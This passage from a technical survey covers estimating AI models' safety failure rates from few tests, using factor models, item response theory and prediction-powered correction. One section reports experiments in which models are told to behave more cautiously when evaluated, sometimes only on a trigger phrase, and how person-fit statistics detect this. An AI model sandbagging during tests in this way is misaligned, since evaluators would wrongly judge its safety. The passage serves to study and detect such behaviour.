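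Two smaller results show how much the strength of the pattern depends on the data. *SimBA* (2025) used results on a single dataset to predict performance on MMLU and on HELM, a broad collection of language tests, with negligible error. The paper suggests that these benchmarks may be saturated, which would leave few differences between models to predict. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts the scores of 34 recent models on difficult science questions from their scores on software repair. The correlation was 0.72, and the 95% prediction interval was ±16.2 points.

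### Three factors in safety benchmarks

The benchmarks above mostly measure capability. For safety, the main evidence comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a project by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute. They ran up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total, and collected one response per model and prompt. They then removed prompts that had no answers or on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

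| Benchmark | What earns a pass | Grader | Prompts | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
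| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text similarity | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model an ability score on each of the eight benchmarks. They then ran a factor analysis on the resulting table of 134 models by eight scores, leaving out models with incomplete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Because the scores measure ability on whole benchmarks, these percentages don't show how well the factors predict results on single prompts.

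The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of the standard test for choosing the number retained three factors and another retained two, and the paper treats only the existence of at least two as robust. It also describes the factor names as summaries that may not correspond to real traits. The third factor in particular may be partly a product of the grading method. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks graded by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the reply, and this shared method could make the models' scores on them correlate.

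In a second analysis, at the level of single prompts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one to four factors directly to the matrix of results from 134 AI models on 5,055 prompts. They scored each fit by the probability it gave to the results of models left out of the fitting. Two factors did much better than one, three did somewhat better than two, and a fourth added little. Averaged over all 677,370 cells, their figures imply that the one-factor fit gave the actual result a probability of 66% (geometric mean) and the three-factor fit 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The comparison starts at one factor, so it does not show how much of the 66% comes from knowing only which prompts are hard.

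Other prompt-level results are similar. Fisch and colleagues found that 16 or fewer singular vectors explain over half of the variance in their matrices, which is useful but leaves much of it unexplained. If a single ability explained all shared patterns, results on different prompts would be independent once that ability was known. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that results in real data remain dependent, so each added question contributes less new information than the single-ability theory predicts.

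Pairs of very similar models show most directly what the factors leave out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs that a 40-prompt test could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in such a pair still got different results on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the suite. Some of this was random variation between runs. When the tests were repeated, a model's results changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25% of TruthfulQA prompts, where the grader is very sensitive to wording. Random variation probably doesn't account for all of the difference, so two models with nearly the same abilities can fail on quite different prompts.

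### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Models that were better at refusing the harmful requests in HarmBench were also better at refusing those in SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. Both abilities were negatively correlated with answering the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A factor model can represent this pattern because the same factor can raise the chance of failure on one prompt and lower it on another. An average failure rate over both harmful and harmless prompts hides the pattern. Suppose a strict model answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 40% of harmless ones, while a lenient model answers 40% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models have a failure rate of 22.5%.

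Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that such mixed averages are also harder to estimate from a few prompts. They combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into one score and predicted how models would rank on it from 25 adaptively chosen prompts. The correlation between predicted and true ranks was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that stricter models scored higher on all three benchmarks. An evaluator who wants to know about both kinds of failure should therefore estimate a separate rate for each.

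### Short tests of safety

In a two-parameter model, the information from a prompt is a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the AI model's chance of passing. The most informative prompts are those with high discrimination that the AI model has an even chance of passing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this measure to build a fixed 25-prompt test for each of the three factors. They calibrated the tests on a random 75% of the AI models and tried them on the rest. The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points.

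| Factor | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen prompts | Rank correlation, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen prompts did better in every case, though only very slightly for contextual harm. The paper also evaluates adaptive tests, which pick each prompt based on the model's earlier results. With ten prompts, the adaptive tests had 18% to 34% lower error than random prompts on three of the eight benchmarks. With 50 prompts, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. In concurrent work, Spagliardi and colleagues apply adaptive tests to six safety benchmarks.

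Errors of 4 to 7 points are small enough to sort strict models from lenient ones but too large to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts. The calibration and test models were also split at random, so each test model had contemporaries, and often close relatives, in the calibration set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show that the same prompts will stay informative for future models.

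### Detecting models that hide their failures

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which researchers call sandbagging. The term usually means deliberate underperformance, but in the experiments of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, sandbagging makes models look safer than they are. They used a system prompt to tell each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some instructions applied to every request, some only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

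The main detection method, called person-fit, checks whether a model's pattern of results is plausible given its ability. Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 95% chance of refusing one request and a 10% chance of refusing another. The probability that it refuses only the first is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, while the probability that it refuses only the second is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Both patterns contain one refusal, so they give the same pass rate. The person-fit statistic adds up the log-probabilities of the model's results over the whole test, subtracts the total expected at the model's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A very low value means the pattern is improbable for a model of that ability.

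With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught 90% of runs in which models were more cautious about one kind of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious about everything, because those results look like a stricter model's. A second check, which compared the model's ability on 40 prompts with an earlier estimate, flagged 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each type of sandbagging. Their combined false alarm rate must be at least 10%, because the first check alone flags that many ordinary models.

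Each combination of prompt wording and scope had only 10 or 11 runs, and the models sandbagged because they were instructed to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. The check that caught most uniform sandbagging also needs an earlier, honest estimate of the model's ability, which an evaluator of a new model doesn't have. Person-fit also can't distinguish deception from novelty, because a new model that openly fails prompts most models pass, and passes prompts most models fail, produces the same kind of improbable pattern.

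### Correlated errors between models

If two models fail the same prompt, they may share a weakness or it may be a coincidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared weaknesses by measuring how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

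Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, and sharing a company with about 2.2 points. This is encouraging for predicting failures at the frontier, since strong models may make similar mistakes. Wrong answer keys could explain part of the link with accuracy, because strong models would then agree on a correct answer that the benchmark counts as an error.

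These figures cover only questions that both models failed, so they don't show how often models fail the same prompts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some evidence on that. All 15 of its models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions, although when several failed a question, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models failed together on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. Since almost every question has some model that passes it, an evaluator has to know which historical models a target resembles to predict its failures.

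These all test knowledge or reasoning with a fixed list of answers. Safety prompts usually have no such list, so an evaluator can't compare wrong answers in the same way. Two models may comply with a harmful request for unrelated reasons, and the matrix would record a 1 for both.

### When the new model is better than the historical ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well the predictions of 11 methods carry over to new models. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Each method estimated a target model's accuracy on the whole benchmark after testing it on 50 prompts. In the first experiment, the historical models were a random 75% of all models and the targets were the rest. In the second, the historical models were the weakest half and the targets were the strongest 30%. The table gives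 the average absolute error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | Targets similar to historical models | Targets better than historical models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Matrix completion by principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
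| Predictions corrected with random tests (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With similar models, a simple method did almost as well as any other. It runs a random sample of prompts on the target and uses the historical models to learn how results on those prompts relate to accuracy on the whole benchmark. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best one hardly helped, so the researchers concluded that the choice of prompts matters little. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, later beat both the random sample and the best of 10,000 with 30 historical models by choosing less redundant prompts and using a more flexible regression. Their selection method performed poorly when there were very few historical models. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), methods that chose prompts from their text alone often had larger errors than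 random selection.

When the target models were better than the historical models, the regression methods and matrix completion had about three times the error of a plain random sample. One likely reason is that a regression learns only from prompts on which the historical models differ. If all of them failed a prompt, it gets a weight of zero, so a new model's pass doesn't change the estimate. Likewise, if all of them passed a prompt, a new model's failure doesn't change the estimate. This second error matters more for safety, but Zhang, Dorner and Hardt didn't measure its size because they tested only targets that were better than the historical models.

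Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the exception, because it uses random tests of the target to correct its own predictions. It beat the plain random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even with better targets. On average, it reduced error by a modest 12.6% with 50 prompts and 2.3% with 200.

The simple regression had an average error of 2.9 points with 50 prompts, while random sampling had 3.3 with 100. These averages don't quite support the paper's claim that random sampling with twice as many prompts beats every other method, even on similar models.

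To explain which targets are hard to predict, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how similar each one is to the historical models, using the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each fail 10% of prompts independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. They disagree on the other 9% of prompts, so each fails 4.5% alone and both fail 5.5%, which means that just over half of each model's failures are shared. For almost every method except plain random sampling, error tended to be larger when the target model was less similar to the historical models. Even AIPW showed this pattern, because its precision depends on how accurate its predictions are.

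Most new releases are probably easier to predict than the targets in the second experiment, since an evaluator normally has results for more than the weakest half of existing models. But predictions also get worse in tests based on actual release dates. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, BenchPress predicted the newest third of models less accurately when it learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models to choose five benchmarks and then predicted newer models' scores on the others. On HELM's scores, the predictions captured the general difference between old and new models, which made them look as good as predictions for a random set of models. With that difference removed, the share of variance explained was 0.31 lower than for random sets, so the predictions were much worse at telling the new models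 apart, which is usually what an evaluator wants to do.

### Failures that no shared factor predicts

Some failures are specific to one model. Suppose the target model is vulnerable to requests written as legal contracts, but no historical model is. The historical results then contain no information about which prompts trigger this failure, so the fitted prompt vectors can't represent it. Adding more factors doesn't help, because they come from the same results. Testing a contract prompt can reveal the failure on that prompt, but the factor model doesn't show which other prompts are similar.

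A hypothetical bank of 1,000 prompts shows how this biases the estimate. Historical models fail 10 of the prompts. The target fails the same 10 and also 30 contract prompts, so its true failure rate is 4%. A random sample of 100 prompts finds four failures on average, one from the shared 10 and three from the contract prompts. If the factor model still predicts a failure rate of 1% for the other 900 prompts, the completed row has 4 + 9 = 13 failures, or 1.3%. The random sample alone gives the correct 4% on average. The unexpected failures might also change the target's vector, but that would raise the predictions for prompts that historical models failed, and most of the target's failures are on other prompts.

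New training can change a model along an existing factor or create a new pattern of failure. If a developer trains a model to refuse more often, its position on refusal strictness changes, and a few tests are enough to locate it again. If the training teaches it to comply whenever a certain phrase appears, no historical model shows that behaviour, and the problem is the same as with the contracts. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one model through the same online service two months apart and found that its results differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA prompts, compared with the 2.0% they expected from chance. An evaluator who treats the older row of results as current could predict the target from a model that no longer exists.

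Historical results also can't rule out failures on prompts that every earlier model passed. Suppose 30 models all passed a prompt. If they were independent draws from a population of models, the failure probability for the next model from that population could still be as high as 9.5%, because the probability of 30 passes would then be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. For 192 models, the same calculation gives 1.5%. Real models are related to each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would, and a new kind of model may not belong to the population. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues left such prompts out of their analysis, although a new model's failures would be most surprising on these prompts.

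A lack of close peers gives some warning that a model's scores will be hard to predict. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, prediction error varied about fortyfold between models, and it rose when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all models whose scores closely tracked the target's. They say their method can't reliably predict the scores of a model with no such peer. They also trained a second model to estimate the reliability of each prediction, partly from how much different prediction methods disagreed. The median error was 1.83 points among the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable. But a target can match its peers on every published score and still have a weakness that none of those benchmarks tests.

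### How selective publication distorts the factors

The factors also depend on which results developers publish. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, most scores for frontier models come from the developers themselves, and independent checks follow weeks or months later. Many of the scores behind BenchPress also come from developers, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos are inconsistent about how many. They say in one place that about half of the scores come from outside the model's own developer, and in another that about four fifths come from the developer's own materials.

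Leaving out bad results makes the average look better, and it can also create a correlation that doesn't exist. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 5% or 25% on each of two benchmarks, and that all four combinations are equally common. The two failure rates are then unrelated. Now suppose developers publish nothing about models that do badly on both:

| Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Published? |
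|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 5% | 25% | Yes |
| 25% | 5% | Yes |
| 25% | 25% | No |

Among the published models, the correlation is −0.5, and the average failure rate on each benchmark falls from 15% to 11.7%. A factor model fitted to these results would fit a negative relationship between failure rates on A and B, so it would predict too few failures on B for a new model that fails often on A. The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the models themselves.

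Hiding published scores and predicting them can't reveal the bias from selective publication, since the hidden scores went through the same selection. BenchPress's error of 4.6 points applies to published scores. Its predictions of unpublished ones could be less accurate and tend to be too favourable to the developer's model. Missing scores also limit which methods researchers can check on new models. In one comparison in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, 65 new models had scores on the benchmarks that one method chose, but only 12 had scores on those chosen by another. To measure how much selection has distorted the factors, an evaluator would have to run a random sample of the missing tests.

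## Correcting predicted cells to get an unbiased failure rate

Averaging the target model's row after matrix completion can give a badly wrong failure rate, because fitting the historical models well doesn't guarantee that the predictions are right on average for a new one. To correct the estimate, an evaluator can run a random sample of real tests, measure how far off the predictions are on that sample, and adjust the average by the difference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this approach its usual name. Its method produces valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the algorithm that made the predictions.

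### Why the average of a completed row is biased

Suppose an evaluator tests the target on 100 randomly chosen prompts from a bank of 1,000, and the target fails 12. The factor model's predictions average 9% on the 100 tested prompts and 7% over the whole bank. That makes 70 predicted failures in total, 9 on the tested prompts and 61 on the untested ones. Adding the 12 observed failures to the 61 predicted for the untested prompts gives 73, so the average of the completed row is 7.3%.

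On the tested prompts, though, the factor model predicted 9 failures and the target had 12. If the predictions are also three points too low on the other 900 prompts, the average of the completed row is 2.7 points too low. In general:

bias = (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction on untested prompts − true failure rate on untested prompts)

A larger evaluation doesn't remove this bias unless it covers a larger share of the bank. If the evaluator tests 1,000 prompts out of 10,000, the bias is still 2.7 points, while the standard error of a plain random sample falls from 3.25 points to 1.03. An interval calculated from the completed row is also too narrow, because it counts predictions for untested prompts as real results. When Fisch and colleagues tried this, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. In some cases the estimate also had a larger error than the average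 of the tested prompts alone.

### Adding back the average error

Let fⱼ be the prediction for prompt j and yⱼ the result the target would get on it. The failure rate over the bank is exactly the average of f over all N prompts plus the average of y − f over all N prompts. The evaluator knows the first average and can estimate the second from the n random tests:

θ̂ = (sum of f over the bank)/N + (sum of y − f over the tested prompts)/n

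In the example, the corrected estimate is 7 + (12 − 9) = 10%, which can also be written as 12 − (9 − 7). The predicted failure rate was 9% for the tested prompts and 7% for the whole bank, so the evaluator lowers the observed 12% by 2 percentage points.

An example with a bank of four prompts shows why the estimate is unbiased. The predictions below are poor. They average 25% when the true failure rate is 50%, and they give prompt 4 only a 10% chance of failure. The last column shows the corrected estimate if the evaluator tests only that row's prompt.

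| Prompt | Result | Prediction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15 |

The four estimates average 50%, which is the true rate. One of them is above 100% because the correction doesn't keep estimates between 0% and 100%. When failures are uncommon, the correction can also give a negative failure rate.

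Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades under the name "difference estimator", a connection made in the title of *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026). *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) traces the estimator to work from 1976 and notes that it is unbiased whatever the quality of the predictions. The formula is also a special case of AIPW, the corrected method that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested.

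Prediction-powered inference originally averaged the predictions over only the untested prompts. In the example, that average is 6.8% and the estimate is 9.8% instead of 10%. Fisch and colleagues average over the whole bank and show that the two versions are equally precise in large samples if each uses the best scaling for its predictions.

### What a wrong factor model costs

The correction works even if the factor model is wrong. In the earlier example, the target fails 40 of 1,000 prompts, including 10 that the historical models also fail and 30 contract prompts that only the target fails. Suppose the factor model predicts certain failure on the first 10 and a certain pass on everything else. Its predictions average 1%, which is three percentage points too low. Random tests measure this error correctly on average, so the corrected estimate averages 4%, the true failure rate.

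A poor factor model makes the estimate less precise, because the precision depends on how much the errors y − f vary between prompts. In the contract example, their variance is 0.029, compared with 0.038 for the results, so the interval for the bank rate is about 13% narrower than with random testing alone. If the factor model had predicted all 40 failures, there would have been no error to estimate.

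More generally, let ρ be the correlation between predictions and results across prompts, and σ² the variance of the results. If the predictions are scaled to minimize the variance of the errors, that variance is (1 − ρ²)σ². For the bank rate, the corrected estimate therefore has 1 − ρ² times the variance of the sample average.

For the population rate, the gain is smaller. The bank is itself a sample of possible prompts, and predicting its cells doesn't reduce the uncertainty this causes. The variance has two parts:

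variance = σ²/N + (1/n − 1/N)(1 − ρ²)σ²

The first part comes from the choice of the bank and the second from the untested prompts. Dividing by σ²/n, the variance of the sample average, gives

relative variance = 1 − (1 − n/N)ρ²

With ρ = 0.6 and a tenth of the bank tested, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.676. The interval's width is proportional to the square root, 0.82, so the interval is about 18% narrower, and 100 tests give as precise an estimate as 148 random ones. The table shows how much narrower the interval is for other correlations.

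| Correlation ρ | Population rate, 10% tested | Population rate, 50% tested | Bank rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 18% | 40% |

If ρ is 0.6 in the worked example, the 95% interval for the population rate runs from 4.8% to 15.2%, compared with 5.6% to 18.4% from the 100 tests alone.

Even predictions that match every failure probability exactly may not correlate highly with the results, because a single run is partly random. Suppose the target fails half the prompts 4% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 12%. Predictions equal to these probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.25 with the results of single runs, and would narrow the interval by about 3%. Reaching 0.6 at the same overall rate requires much more predictable failures, for example if the target fails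 a tenth of the prompts about 70% of the time and the rest about 5.5% of the time.

### Keeping a result from predicting itself

So far the predictions have been fixed in advance, but in practice the evaluator also uses the target's results to fit the target's vector. If the evaluator measures the prediction errors on those same results, the errors look too small. Some completion algorithms keep the real results in the completed row, so the apparent error on every tested prompt is zero. The correction is then also zero, and the estimate is the biased average of the completed row. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this problem label leakage.

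The simplest solution is to fit the factor model with half of the tests and measure its errors on the other half, but then each result does only one of the two jobs. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every result for both by means of cross-fitting. With 100 tests and ten groups, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Divide the 100 tested prompts at random into ten groups of ten.
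2. Hide the target's results for one group, complete the matrix from everything else, and record the predictions for the hidden prompts.
3. Do the same for each of the other groups, so that every tested prompt has a prediction made without its own result.
4. For each untested prompt, average the ten predictions.
5. Apply the correction.

Zrnic and Candès used cross-fitting to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest was lost between 2000 and 2015. They had satellite images of the whole area and ground checks for a few hundred parcels of land. Cross-fitting gave narrower confidence intervals than splitting the data, and the intervals changed less when they drew a different random sample of parcels.

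Cross-fitting makes the uncertainty harder to calculate because the ten fits share most of their data, so their errors are not independent. To justify the usual confidence interval, Zrnic and Candès assume that the predictions are stable, meaning that with more data they settle towards some fixed set of predictions, which don't have to be correct. This assumption is hard to check for a complex algorithm, but it should hold for one whose predictions change little when a single data point changes. Zrnic and Candès warn that it may fail if the number of groups grows with the data, for example when each group contains only one result.

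### Scaling down bad predictions

The correction removes bias, but bad predictions can still make the interval wider than random testing would. Suppose the target fails 12% of prompts, so its results have a variance of 0.106. If the predictions are unrelated to the results and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors have a variance of 0.106 + 0.04 = 0.146. This makes the interval about 17% wider when the bank is large.

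Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ. In the form that Fisch and colleagues use, the estimate is

θ̂ = observed failure rate − λ × (mean prediction on tested prompts − mean prediction on the bank)

With λ = 0 this is the plain sample average, and with λ = 1 it is the full correction. In the worked example, λ = 0.5 gives 12 − 0.5 × 2 = 11%. The weight that minimises the variance of the estimate is the covariance of predictions and results divided by the variance of the predictions. It is zero when the predictions are uncorrelated with the results. When the predictions rank the prompts well, the weight is below 1 if they are too spread out and above 1 if they are too close together.

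*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervals with this weight are guaranteed to improve on those from the real results alone only in large samples, although Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic say they always do. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few tests, and an error in λ can reduce precision by more than the predictions increase it. For normally distributed data, the scaled estimate beats the sample average only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 tests and 0.10 with 100. This rule is only a rough guide for pass-or-fail results, which aren't normally distributed. In one experiment on protein structures, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real values, so four results should have been enough by this rule, but the estimate improved only with about ten or more.

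Estimating λ from the same tests also makes the interval too narrow. The usual calculation treats λ as known, so the reported interval can't be wider than the ordinary one, even when the true error is larger. On the protein data with 20 results, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did. Mani and colleagues avoid this by estimating λ on one half of the tests, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging. This version is unbiased, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as the ordinary ones. However, it needs a somewhat higher correlation to be worthwhile, about 0.35 with 20 tests and 0.14 with 100. An evaluator could also keep the estimate unbiased by choosing λ before testing begins, for example by treating some historical models as if they were targets.

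### CollabEval

Fisch and colleagues combine matrix completion, cross-fitting and the scaling weight in CollabEval. For each group of prompts, they hide the results of all target models at once and keep those of the historical models, so the prediction for a tested prompt can't use another target's result on the same prompt. They use ten groups by default, but the number of groups hardly matters. With half of the prompts tested, two groups gave intervals 12.6% narrower than those from random sampling, and ten groups gave intervals 12.5% narrower.

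They tested CollabEval on five datasets, none of which measures refusals or harmful behaviour:

| Dataset | What the score measures | Target models | Historical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Whether GPT-4 Turbo prefers the response to a baseline's | The 17 newest | 204 |
| MMLU | Correct multiple-choice answers | 6 | 102 |
| Attributed question answering | Whether the given evidence supports the answer | 2 at a time | 19 |
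| WMT24++ | Translation quality, scored automatically | 2 at a time | 13 in each of 55 languages |
| SWE-bench | Whether a patch resolves a software issue | 1 or 2 at a time | 11 or 10 |

The CollabEval experiments ran 10,000 trials per setting. Each trial drew a new bank by resampling the prompts with replacement, then estimated each target's score from a fraction of that bank. The true value was the target's average over the original prompts. The results therefore measure how well CollabEval estimates a population rate, and some error remains even when every prompt in the bank is tested.

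The intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%. With half of the prompts tested and ten groups, actual coverage was between 89.1% and 90.2% on every dataset, and it was also close to 90% when less than a fifth of the prompts had been tested. But a small fraction of a dataset can still be many tests. MMLU has over 14,000 questions, so a tenth of it is about 1,400 tests per target, and a tenth of WMT24++ is about 100 tests in each language. Good coverage at these sizes is weak evidence of good coverage for an evaluator with only 20 results.

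When only a small fraction of the prompts were tested, the intervals were on average over 20% narrower than those from random sampling. On attributed question answering, they were over 30% narrower. The advantage was largest with about 10% to 20% of prompts tested and shrank after that, as the variance formula predicts.

These reductions alone don't prove that the estimates are better. CollabEval estimates λ from the same tests as the failure rate and then treats it as known, so its reported intervals can't be wider than the ordinary ones. Mani and colleagues expected their warning to apply to any method that, like CollabEval, combined cross-fitted predictions with a tuned weight. The measured error is better evidence. On average, CollabEval was as accurate with about 45% of the prompts tested as random sampling was with 60%, which implies a correlation of about 0.67 between predictions and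 results under the variance formula. The interval reduction of 12.5% with half of the prompts tested implies a correlation of 0.68, so the reported widths seem about right at these sample sizes.

Going from 60% to 45% saves a quarter of the tests. On a benchmark of 500 software tasks, that would be 75 runs, or $107 to $140 per model at the SWE-bench Verified prices that Shi and colleagues collected. The saving would be much larger for evaluations that cost hundreds of dollars per cell, but those usually have too few prompts for the method to work well.

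CollabEval also had lower error than three other methods. The first was the uncorrected average of the completed row. The second corrected its predictions but didn't fit a factor model, and instead predicted each result from the historical models' average score on that prompt. CollabEval's advantage over this method shows that learning which historical models the target resembles reduces error. The third, Anchor Points, tests a small set of prompts chosen to represent the rest. It sometimes did quite well when it tested a larger share of the prompts, but its results varied much more between datasets, and it doesn't provide valid confidence intervals.

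The benefit of extra factors depends on the dataset. With half of the MMLU questions tested, the interval was 5.0% narrower with one factor of the singular value decomposition and 10.6% narrower with up to 16. The variance formula implies that the correlation rose from about 0.44 to 0.63. The reduction in width grew from 9.3% to 17.5% on attributed question answering, but only from 9.3% to 10.7% on SWE-bench, where a single factor seems to capture most of the useful information.

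Fisch and colleagues also varied the set of historical models, from 2% of the available models to all of them. They chose the highest-scoring models, the lowest-scoring ones or a random selection, and tested half of the prompts each time. Coverage was stable throughout. Larger sets gave narrower intervals, and random selections did slightly better than the other two. The lowest-scoring models helped least, but even they gave more precise estimates than random sampling did.

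With the correction, unsuitable historical models mainly make the estimate less precise, whereas they made the uncorrected matrix completion that Zhang and colleagues tested much less accurate than random sampling. But in three of the five datasets in the CollabEval experiments, the target models come from the same pool as the historical models, which probably makes the targets easier to predict than a new frontier model would be.

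### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to know whether a new model has a higher failure rate than another. If both are targets, the evaluator can test them on the same prompts (paired sampling) or draw a separate random sample for each. Paired sampling helps when the models tend to fail on the same prompts, because a sample that happens to be hard then raises both estimated failure rates, and the increase largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

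Suppose two models each fail 12% of prompts and their results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5. With 100 tests per model, the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of 4.6 points if the models are tested on separate samples of prompts and 3.25 points if they are tested on the same prompts. Using the same prompts makes the confidence interval 29% narrower without any predictions.

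CollabEval with paired sampling gave the narrowest intervals for comparisons between two targets. When few prompts had been tested, these intervals were on average over 30% narrower than those from random sampling, with the largest gains in translation and attributed question answering. Part of this gain comes from pairing, because the random sampling baseline used a separate sample for each target. CollabEval's intervals were also narrower than those from ordinary paired sampling, but by a smaller margin. CollabEval uses different values of λ for a comparison than for the individual failure rates, because pairing already removes some of the variation that the predictions would otherwise explain.

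The two kinds of sampling performed almost identically when estimating a single model's failure rate. They are also effectively the same when the evaluator compares a target with a historical model that has results on the whole bank, because the historical model already has a result for every prompt used to test the target. Separate samples can help when there are few historical models, because they cover more prompts, which gives the completion algorithm more varied data.

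### Conditions for a valid interval

The intervals rely on a normal approximation that needs a large number of tests and can be inaccurate when the sample contains few failures. If the target passes every tested prompt, the estimated λ is zero, and CollabEval gives a failure rate of zero with an interval of zero width, as the textbook formula does. The later section on rare failures covers this case.

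The completion algorithm also has to be stable. Fisch and colleagues sketch an argument that their algorithm is stable, but they don't prove it and rely mainly on the coverage in their experiments as evidence.

The 90% confidence level applies to each interval separately. With 17 target models, an average of 1.7 intervals would miss the true failure rate even if the method worked perfectly. To be 90% sure that all 17 intervals are right, an evaluator could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10% chance of error equally among them. Each interval would then be about two thirds wider.

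Most importantly, the tested prompts have to be a random sample, because the evaluator uses the prediction errors on them to estimate the errors on all the others. Suppose that in the worked example the runs on four of the 12 failed prompts had crashed and left no result. The evaluator would see 8 failures in 96 tests, or 8.3%. If the mean prediction on those 96 prompts were still 9%, the corrected estimate would be 6.3% instead of 10%. More tests wouldn't remove this bias if runs kept crashing on prompts the target would fail. An evaluator can deliberately test some prompts more often than others and still get a valid estimate by weighting the errors, as long as the sampling probabilities are known.

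## Choosing which prompts to test when estimating a failure rate

An evaluator who tests prompts at random uses many runs on prompts whose results are easy to predict. If every historical model passed a prompt, the target model will probably pass it too, so running it adds little information about the failure rate. Favoring prompts whose results are hard to predict gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs. But the tested prompts are then not a representative sample of the bank, so a plain average of their results is biased.

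### Weighting results by their sampling probability

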